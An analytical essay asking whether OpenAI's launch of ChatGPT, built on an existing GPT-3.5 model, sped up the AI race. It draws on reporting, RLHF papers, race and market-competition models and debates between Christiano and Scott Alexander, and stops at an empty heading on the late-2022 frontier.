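# The ChatGPT launch and the AI race: the effects of a product built on an existing model

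## What was launched and what followed

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, released it on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. It ran on a model that had finished training months earlier, and its makers have said the model was not fundamentally more capable than models that developers could already pay to use. Within three months, Google had announced a rival chatbot, Microsoft had put an OpenAI model into its search engine, and venture capital firms were competing for OpenAI's shares.

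Productization means turning an existing model into something people can easily use, without training a more capable one. One claim about AI risk is that productization is strategically neutral, meaning that it has no material effect on how fast developers build more powerful AI, how many of them try, or how much care they take. ChatGPT looks like a counterexample, but judging whether it is one requires knowing what OpenAI had built, what the company thought it was doing, and what happened next.

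### The model and the chatbot

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network over vast amounts of human writing and adjusts the parameters so that the words that really came next get higher probabilities. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than 175 billion learned connections.

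OpenAI sold access to its models through a programming interface (API), which let a developer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get back the model's continuation. Developers could also type to the model directly on a web page called the playground. By the autumn of 2022, outsiders had been using OpenAI's language models for some time, but most of them were software developers.

A language model straight from its first training continues text, and this is not the same as answering a question. It may well follow one question with three more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. OpenAI found it tricky to get what users wanted out of GPT-3, Kahn reports. The company's remedy was fine-tuning: further training of the finished model on a smaller, targeted set of data. OpenAI (2022) described the procedure for ChatGPT in its launch post. The starting point was a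 model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. People whom OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which tunes a model towards the answers that people prefer. It works as follows:

1. The model produces several alternative answers at some point in a conversation, and trainers rank them from best to worst.
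2. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate a given answer.
3. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that its answers score better with the reward model. OpenAI went through several rounds of this.

In its launch post, OpenAI showed the difference tuning can make. It asked both ChatGPT and InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow instructions, about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus had come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that this kind of tuning also has drawbacks. ChatGPT was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers, and it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense because the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check answers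 against.

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, including any that only their developers have seen. ChatGPT was not at the frontier when it came out, because OpenAI had already spent months testing a stronger model, GPT-4, which was nearly ready.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI first built the chat interface to improve its models. According to Kahn, one OpenAI team thought conversation would suit reinforcement learning because a person's replies constantly show whether the last answer was good, and the team started building in early 2022. The first outside testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people didn't know what they were supposed to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but that effort stalled too, partly because the company lacked the right training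 data.

Forbes, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and reversed course in November. By then the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were drawing a great deal of attention to AI. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times column, recounts that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. The order confused some of them because the plan had been to release GPT-4 early in 2023, together with a few chatbots for trying it. ChatGPT became public thirteen days after the order. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the OpenAI Podcast that the company still had to decide the night before whether to launch.

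Accounts of the motive differ. Roose cites unnamed people with knowledge of the company, who said that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. These executives also reasoned that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. In *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not mention rivals in his account. He writes that the company had watched developers enjoy talking to the model in the playground, and thought a demonstration would show people something important about the future and help make the models better and safer. Kahn raises a third possibility, that the launch helped OpenAI in a large funding round then under way. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

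OpenAI may have had all of these motives at once, and the launch post, Roose's reporting and Altman's essay all mention the wish for feedback. The evidence for the fear of rivals is anonymous testimony, but Roose published it within about two months of the launch, whereas Altman wrote two years later and had a reputation to protect. If Roose's sources were right, some competitive pressure existed before ChatGPT did. In that case, the launch was partly a result of the AI race, the kind of competition in which developers hurry or take less care because they fear others will get ahead, and cannot have been the race's only origin.

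### What OpenAI expected

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to be a sensation. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), an article in The Atlantic, includes one employee's account of a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees not directly involved in the launch, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. People inside the company called it a "low-key research preview", and Altman, announcing it that day, called it an early demo and "very much a research release".

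Brockman expected no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Others thought of BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released some months earlier, which had flopped. Roose adds that some staff, who saw stronger systems every day, thought a chatbot on an old model might seem boring. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the technology podcast BG2Pod that it was free at first because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to shut it down after a month.

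Much of this is recollection, and a story of accidental success is flattering, but the company's conduct supports it. ChatGPT had frequent outages in its first two months because OpenAI ran short of processing power, which is hard to explain if the company had planned for tens of millions of users. The surprise limits what can be inferred about intentions from the launch. Whatever effects ChatGPT had on other developers, OpenAI's staff did not foresee them on anything like the scale that Altman now describes, so they would have had little to consider under a rule that developers weigh a product's consequences beforehand.

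### How many people used it

People used ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks. In the first 24 hours, Kahn writes, a software executive had it debug code, a food blogger got a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies and a dermatologist asked it medical questions. About a week after the launch, Roose (2022), in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, called it the best AI chatbot yet released to the general public.

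Writers often confuse OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's growth with those from outsiders. OpenAI counted one million users within five days, ten times the highest bet. In December Brockman posted that the number had reached two million, and Altman asked him to delete the post, saying it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. With OpenAI keeping quiet, outsiders supplied the figures.

The most famous figure for ChatGPT's growth is 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) cites this figure from a note by the bank UBS, which used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. The note's claim that no consumer application had grown faster rests on the same data. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports a different figure, 123 million, also from a UBS research note.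 For comparison, UBS estimated that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram two and a half years.

At the start of February, two people familiar with OpenAI's internal figures gave Roose a much lower number, saying ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day.

| Measure, about two months after launch | People with knowledge of OpenAI's figures, via Roose | UBS, from Similarweb data, via Hu |
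|---|---|---|
| Users | more than 30 million | about 100 million a month |
| Daily traffic | about 5 million visits | about 13 million unique visitors |

Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a person can open a web page without creating an account. But the daily figures conflict if they count the same thing, because 13 million different visitors must make at least 13 million visits. Willison, writing in February 2023, thought the insiders' number much more reliable because Similarweb relies on data from some browser extensions. That seems right, although nobody outside OpenAI could check the insiders' figure either. It is safe to say that ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users in two months. The record is plausible even on the lower figure, since Instagram, by Roose's account, took nearly a year to reach ten million users.

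ChatGPT kept growing after the first rush of users, which rules out the idea that the rush was a fad. According to Altman's essay, it had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 300 million a little over a year later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. These later figures don't show how large the audience was in January 2023, when rival companies were deciding what to do.

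### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, looking back after a year, named Google's Bard, Microsoft's new Bing and Meta's LLaMA among the releases that came after ChatGPT. In order of date, the main events up to the release of GPT-4 were these:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- 5 December 2022: OpenAI's count of users passes one million.
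- 21 December 2022: The New York Times reports that managers at Google have declared a "code red".
- 23 January 2023: Microsoft and OpenAI announce a larger partnership, with new investment from Microsoft.
- 1 February 2023: OpenAI announces ChatGPT Plus, a subscription at $20 a month.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, a chatbot, and opens it to a group of testers.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft presents a version of its search engine Bing with an OpenAI model inside.
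- 24 February 2023: Meta releases LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

The order of these events does not show what caused them. GPT-4 is last in the list, but it was nearly finished, and its release already planned for early 2023, before OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT. Any of the other companies may also have had work under way that would have come out in some form that spring. Or they may have had the means all along but no pressing reason to use them until they saw the public take to a chatbot.

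That second possibility makes the case awkward for anyone who thinks product work is harmless. OpenAI had added a conversational manner and a free web page to a model from early in the year, and some of the largest companies in the world then changed their plans, or appeared to. If the model was not new, what set off the reaction, and does the answer refute the idea that product work does not affect the development of more powerful AI?

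## When would product work be strategically neutral?

The case for strategic neutrality starts from a view about where the danger lies. A chatbot that gets a recipe wrong is a nuisance, on this view, and the serious risk comes from systems much more powerful than any that exist. A company that puts a friendlier face on an old model has not brought those systems any closer. Set out as an argument, it goes:

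1. The serious risks come from AI more powerful than today's, so what matters is how fast developers build it, how many of them try, and how much care they take.
2. Only advances at the frontier change any of these things.
3. Productization does not advance the frontier, because nobody trains a more capable base model.
4. So productization is strategically neutral.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. Someone could dispute premise 1 by pointing to the harm that existing systems do, but ChatGPT's launch has little bearing on that. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, that developers, investors and governments change their plans when models get better and not when products do. This is a claim about how people behave, so a technical comparison can't establish it. Proof that ChatGPT was no more capable than the models already for sale would secure premise 3 but leave premise 2 as doubtful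 as before.

A milder version of premise 2 is easier to believe, namely that products affect the development of powerful AI, but too little to matter compared with other influences. Testing it requires some idea of how large the effect is, as well as a reason to think it exists.

### How a product could matter

A product's most obvious effect is to show people what models can already do. Before ChatGPT, an investor who had never opened a developer's account had little idea what language models could do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, attributed ChatGPT's impact to a big mismatch between what people thought language models could do and what they could really do (*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, 2023, and the comments below it). How much correcting this mismatch matters depends on whose beliefs were wrong. Google's engineers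 built such models and had little to learn from a demonstration. Their superiors and the people who fund start-ups may have had more to learn.

Before ChatGPT launched, AI companies could know that a model was able to hold a conversation without knowing whether people wanted to talk to it. OpenAI's staff badly underestimated the demand, and their rivals are unlikely to have predicted it any better. The launch revealed the demand to everyone at once, so rivals learned of it without having to release a product of their own.

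Demand brings revenue, which can pay for training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. But answering users also takes chips, often the same kind that developers use for training. A product that loses money on every user will slow training down unless investors make up the difference. Investors often do, because they are buying a share of the revenue they expect years later, so a popular product can finance a large training run long before it makes a profit.

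Users also supply data. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a loop in which people's prompts, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users, who supply more data. The paper also cites work by other economists suggesting that the loop may be weak where rivals can get similar data, or where the model soon learns all it can from the data. Such data may also be more useful for tuning a chatbot than for training a much larger model, in which case the loop would entrench one company without making AI more powerful. Similarly, a famous product makes hiring easier, but a researcher who moves from one leading laboratory to another adds less to the total effort than one who comes from a different field.

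A launch may also lead rivals to relax their own standards for release. A large company whose chatbot sometimes makes things up risks embarrassment by going first. Once millions of people have tolerated the same fault in a rival's chatbot, that risk looks smaller, and the company seems to have more to lose by waiting. This could sway even a laboratory that had chosen to wait, as Anthropic had with its chatbot Claude. A company that relaxes its standards for chatbots may still keep strict ones for dangerous systems, but the worry is that the same managers set both, and that a team rushing out a chatbot has less time to test the next model.

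Many of these effects could lead only to another product. If Google responds to ChatGPT with a chatbot built on a model it already has, that is more productization, which a defender of neutrality can accept. The reaction casts doubt on Premise 2 only if it affects the training of more powerful models or the care that developers take with them.

### The overhang argument

Someone can accept that products speed up AI and still think they do no harm. Christiano made a similar argument in January 2023, two months after the launch, when he defended research on RLHF against critics who blamed it for making AI profitable. His reasoning applies to product work too.

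If developers avoid making their models useful in order to slow AI down, they succeed for a while, because people underestimate AI and invest less in it. But this builds up a capability overhang, a gap between what existing models can do and what people know of or use. When somebody eventually closes the gap, a lot changes at once. Early spending also leaves less room for a sudden increase later. A company that spends $10 million on a training run can multiply that by ten very quickly if it sees a reason to, but one already spending $10 billion would have to find $100 billion and enough chips to spend it on. Christiano would therefore rather that the training runs for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society, cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

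The timing matters to him because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen late, when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can study how those systems go wrong. Extra time at that stage would therefore be worth more than time lost now. He concluded that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

Christiano allowed in the comments that one could reasonably call the launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he disputed large estimates of its effect. He thought the mismatch in perceptions was going to disappear sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that if one credits huge effects to ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and so on, the effects soon add up to far more than the variation in AI investment there is to explain. This comes close to the milder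 version of premise 2.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for releasing successively more powerful systems early and learning from their use, on the grounds that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) replied that this argument doesn't justify releasing them quickly. In his view, a company that took it seriously would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI was instead planning to follow ChatGPT with GPT-4 within months.

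People can describe quite different policies as gradual. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI came to think it had been too cautious in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that releasing GPT-2 in stages had been gradual deployment.

Alexander mainly objects that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline". Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have only until dangerous systems arrive, and anything that speeds up the field leaves them less time. As an example, he cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who had moved the expected arrival of superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That would cut the researchers' time from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspects the forecasters overreacted.

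He grants that going faster now could be worth it if it gained time later, if that later time were much more valuable, and if companies and governments behaved well when the stakes rose. He doubts all three. Leads in AI had not lasted, he wrote, since at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's GPT models within months. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had enough work to do on existing systems. And it would be strange to count on companies that are hurrying now to behave well later.

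Suppose a launch brings progress forward by ten weeks, but the early spending leaves less room for growth later, so five of those weeks are regained. Losing ten weeks now to gain five later is a good trade if a later week is worth more than two present ones. More generally, if *r* is the fraction of lost time that is regained and *v* is the value of a later week measured in present weeks, the trade is good when *r* × *v* is greater than 1. Christiano and Alexander could agree on the initial speed-up and still reach opposite verdicts, because they differ about *r* and *v*, and neither is easy to measure.

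But in this example the launch still changes the pace of AI, first speeding it up and then slowing it down, even if the change turns out to be welcome. So anyone who defends product work with the overhang argument has to give up premise 2, at least in its strict form.

It also largely leaves out the number of developers. A company can't spend the same money in both 2023 and 2026, but if it starts training large models in 2023, it may well still be training them in 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this point in the comments on Christiano's post. Besides shorter timelines, he worried most that ChatGPT would draw in more actors, above all Google and Microsoft, which he thought less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. He also expected AI to be harder to regulate with both companies committed to it. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that large firms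 often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that disruptive products might win public support for regulation.

### Why competition might reduce care

A company that causes a disaster also suffers from it, so it needs explaining why a race would make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

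A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take first the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. The price is an extra risk of disaster, *ε*, in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n* on average.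 Gain and price are equal when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. So care falls as teams multiply and as they come to dislike each other's success more.

The same method yields formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

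| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it reveals how close the race is. A leader who knows everyone's capability takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none if the runner-up is right behind. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both numbers at 0.5, the risk is 67% instead of 78%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble. Total ignorance is still always the safest of the three conditions.

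Habryka's worry fits a move across the table, from few teams to many, better than a move down it, from ignorance to knowledge. ChatGPT seems to have added little to what the laboratories building large language models knew about each other. In 2022 they had read each other's papers and could pay to use OpenAI's models, while GPT-4, from which they could have learned most about where OpenAI stood, stayed secret until March 2023. The model behind the table leaves out customers, revenue and dates, and it assumes that one team wins everything and that capabilities never grow. It gives a reason why new competitors could make everyone less careful, but no reason to think that a launch makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

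### A firm deciding whether to release early

Choi and colleagues model market competition between two firms, each with a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology now or test it for one period and then decide. Testing detects some fraction of dangers and never gives a false alarm. Release reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, but a firm can withdraw an unsafe one only after it has done harm. Society bears that harm, and the firm pays for at most part of it. The two technologies are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. A firm that releases early while its rival waits keeps more than half the market later, which Choi and colleagues attribute to factors such as user data and the difficulty of switching.

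A version of their model with round numbers shows how the choice works. The market is worth $100 million in each of two periods. The technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, in which case a firm that has the whole market pays $500 million in damages. Two firms that release together split the market and the damages equally. For simplicity, the example assumes that testing always finds the danger and that the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe.

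Taken by itself, releasing now has an expected loss of $20 million, which is 80% of $100 million minus 20% of $500 million. If both firms wait and test, each expects 80% of half the later market, or $40 million. But suppose a firm can keep 80% of the later market by releasing early and alone. It has an expected loss of $20 million in the first period and expects 80% of $80 million, or $64 million, in the second. Its expected total is $44 million, $4 million more than if both firms wait. If its rival is going to release early, the firm expects $30 million by doing the same and only $16 million by waiting.

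The table gives a firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of the first mover's share.

| Share a lone early firm keeps | Rival waits: release / wait | Rival releases: release / wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 / 40 | 30 / 32 | Both wait |
| 70% | 36 / 40 | 30 / 24 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 44 / 40 | 30 / 16 | Both release |

In the bottom row, both firms release early and earn $30 million each, although they would have earned $40 million each by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the middle row, each firm waits if it expects its rival to wait and releases early if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues attribute this situation to fear of missing out.

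The technology is equally risky in all three rows, which differ only in how much of the market an early firm can keep. So if a launch persuades executives that the first popular chatbot will keep its users, they have a reason to release sooner even though no model has improved. Proof of demand can have the same effect. If the firms learn that the market is worth $150 million a period and the damages stay the same, early release has an expected first-period profit of $20 million, and a firm would release early even without a rival.

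Choi and colleagues also find that competition can produce the opposite mistake, which they call insufficient entry. Suppose the risk in the example is instead 25%, testing catches only 70% of dangers, and a lone early firm keeps 60% of the later market. If both firms release now, each expects $12.5 million. If only one releases, it expects to lose $5 million, while the firm that waits learns from its rival's experience whether the technology is safe and expects $30 million. So both wait and expect about $5.6 million each, less than if both had released.

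This second result makes rivals' behaviour after November 2022 harder to interpret, because a release date alone doesn't show why a company acted. A company that released a chatbot soon after ChatGPT may have been panicking about market share, or it may have been waiting for someone else to find out whether the public would tolerate a chatbot that makes mistakes, and then acted sensibly on the answer.

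*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives some support for the link between first-mover advantage and haste. In its model, two firms can choose any release date, and they release earlier as the first mover's advantage grows. Qi assumes, however, that longer development always makes a system less harmful. That is reasonable if developers use the extra time to fix a chatbot's faults, but doubtful if they use it to make the system more powerful. Both economic models are about when to release a technology that firms already have or are finishing. An early release can be careless without bringing the next generation of AI models any closer, so the economic models help show whether product work is neutral in its effect on care, but are only indirectly relevant to its effect on speed.

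### What would count as evidence

If premise 2 is right, companies' plans for training more powerful models should have been much the same after the launch as they would have been without it. The best evidence against the premise would be internal documents or testimony showing that a company bought more chips for training, or moved people to frontier research, because of ChatGPT. It would also count against neutrality if someone founded a company to train frontier models and cited the launch as a reason, or if a developer cut short its safety tests to catch up. The best evidence for the premise would be plans from before 30 November 2022 that already included the same purchases and models, on roughly the same dates. GPT-4 is an example, since it was nearly finished before the launch.

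Much of the evidence people usually cite about the launch is weaker than this. User numbers show demand, and a jump in a chipmaker's share price shows that investors expected chip sales to rise, but neither shows that anybody trained a more powerful model sooner. Total spending on data centres is better evidence, but companies use them to serve customers as well as to train models. Effects through revenue and hiring would take years to appear, and by then they would be hard to separate from the effects of GPT-4 and everything that came after it.

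Evidence that the launch made people more careful would also count against neutrality. If the launch frightened governments into regulating AI, or led more researchers to work on safety, then product work changed how carefully people develop powerful AI. That would be a good effect, but it would still make premise 2 false.

The effect of OpenAI's launch also differs from the effect of product work in general. Suppose another company would have released an equally popular chatbot by the summer of 2023. The counterfactual effect of ChatGPT, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, might then be a matter of months. But the other company's chatbot would also have been a product, and if rivals would have reacted to it in the same way, the fact that OpenAI was replaceable does not help defend premise 2.

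## How ChatGPT's model compared with existing ones

Premise 3, that productization does not advance the frontier, applies to ChatGPT only if the launch was productization. If OpenAI had put a much better model behind the chat window, rivals would have been reacting to that model, as premise 2 predicts, and the episode would not be evidence against neutrality. So we need to know which models developers could already pay to use, and whether the training OpenAI added in 2022 made them more capable or only easier to use.

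### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI tuned its models several times but changed the base model only once. The base model is the product of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training.

| Model | Released | Base | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 2020 | GPT-3 | Pretraining on a huge body of text |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Imitation of human-written answers, then RLHF |
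| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | New pretraining, on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of human-written answers and of highly rated answers from models |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of sample conversations, then RLHF |

The March date for text-davinci-002 comes from Find AI List, a directory of AI products. The directory is a weak source, but the date is consistent with a base model that finished training early that year.

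Accounts conflict on which base model InstructGPT was built on. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review interview with four of the people who made ChatGPT, calls the January 2022 release of InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5. But OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports starting from the GPT-3 models of 2020, which settles the matter for that release. The mix-up probably arose because OpenAI kept using the name InstructGPT for text-davinci-002, which has a newer base. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT, which is right if he meant text-davinci-002.

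The new base model was a real advance. Christiano, in his exchange with Habryka, said there were significant capability gains between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about it. A week after the launch, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update OpenAI had not previously announced, and by then developers had been paying to use text-davinci-002 for months without knowing that it had a new base model. The stir came only when OpenAI released a product built, several months later, on what was its one big improvement in base capability that year.

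How novel ChatGPT looked depended on which earlier model a person had used. Someone who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 saw two years of progress at once, while a developer who had used text-davinci-002 in the summer of 2022 saw only the effects of the latest tuning and the chat window.

### What tuning changes

Ouyang and colleagues give the fullest account of what this kind of tuning does. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts (the texts people send to a model), and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare, each providing a little evidence of what people like.

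The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and OpenAI adjusts the reward model until the scores predict the raters' choices by this formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The probability is 50% if the two answers have equal scores, and about 88% if A's score is two points higher.

In the last stage, the model writes answers to 31,000 more prompts and an algorithm adjusts it to increase, on average, the quantity

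*r* − *β* × log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, *q* is the probability before this stage began, and *β* sets how much the difference counts. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3 × *β* points. An answer that the earlier model would almost never have written therefore has to score very well to be worth writing. The penalty exists to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, but it also keeps the model near its starting point. That is one reason to think that RLHF mostly makes a model choose better among things it could already write, though the formula doesn't rule out new skills.

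Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. This was partly because GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, which a user can improve by starting the prompt with a few examples. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the better one. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

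Most of the test prompts came from people already using an early version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this might favour the model, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, showed similar preferences.

But a model whose answers people prefer isn't necessarily more capable. RLHF at first lowered the models' scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix some ordinary pretraining back in to recover most of the loss. GPT-3 could already summarise code or follow instructions in other languages, but it needed more careful prompting. The small model that raters preferred to GPT-3 was slightly less truthful than an untuned model of the same size, though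 truthfulness improved in the tuned models of other sizes. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It is hard to say whether that last improvement counts as greater capability, but it made the model more useful.

When OpenAI released text-davinci-003, Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, wrote that tuning the model had taken very little computing power and data compared with pretraining, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. He added that the new model scored higher with raters "without being fundamentally more capable".

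### Was ChatGPT more capable?

Leike used almost the same words about ChatGPT when Heaven interviewed him, saying that it was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had and that the same basic models had been open to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. It was quicker to infer what people wanted, and they could get it through back-and-forth conversation. Fedus agreed that ChatGPT was not a big fundamental advance, but said the conversations OpenAI had added to its training turned out to have "a big positive impact".

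OpenAI had a reason to say that the model was not much more capable than existing ones. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the company had not treated ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced all the same unwanted outputs. That decision would look worse if the model had been much more capable. But Leike made his remark about text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI had no success to play down and no arms race to answer for. I think the testimony is partly self-interested, but the company clearly didn't invent it afterwards.

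Schulman gave no scores, and outsiders could not easily check his claim because OpenAI did not offer developers a chat-tuned model until it released gpt-3.5-turbo on 1 March 2023. By then, the company had updated ChatGPT several times. In *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, Willison noted that the new model cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, which would be unusual for a larger and more powerful system.

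The best available substitute is Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which compares ChatGPT's two closest relatives, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI tuned the newer model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, while the older one had learned only by imitation. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result. One test used both models to classify 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%, a gap of eleven reviews that could be due to chance. With no examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one, and about as accurate as the older one was with examples.

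In this small test of an easy task, the older model did well only if the user knew to show it how, while the newer one did well when simply asked. The difference is minor for a developer who writes a prompt once and uses it a million times. But a person who types a question into a web page will not include four worked examples, and so gets noticeably more wrong answers from the older model.

Poetry fits this account less well. Scale AI found that text-davinci-003 could write rhyming poems on request and made a fair attempt at iambic pentameter, while text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme. Scale AI's test doesn't show whether RLHF taught the newer model something or the older one could have rhymed with better prompting. The newer model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the older model.

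Benchmarks would not measure much of the improvement users reported. They favour tasks a computer can mark, such as sorting texts and answering questions, but Ouyang and colleagues found that these made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for. Brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. So users could be right that ChatGPT was much better at what they wanted, even if Schulman was right that scores had barely moved.

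### The frontier in late 2022

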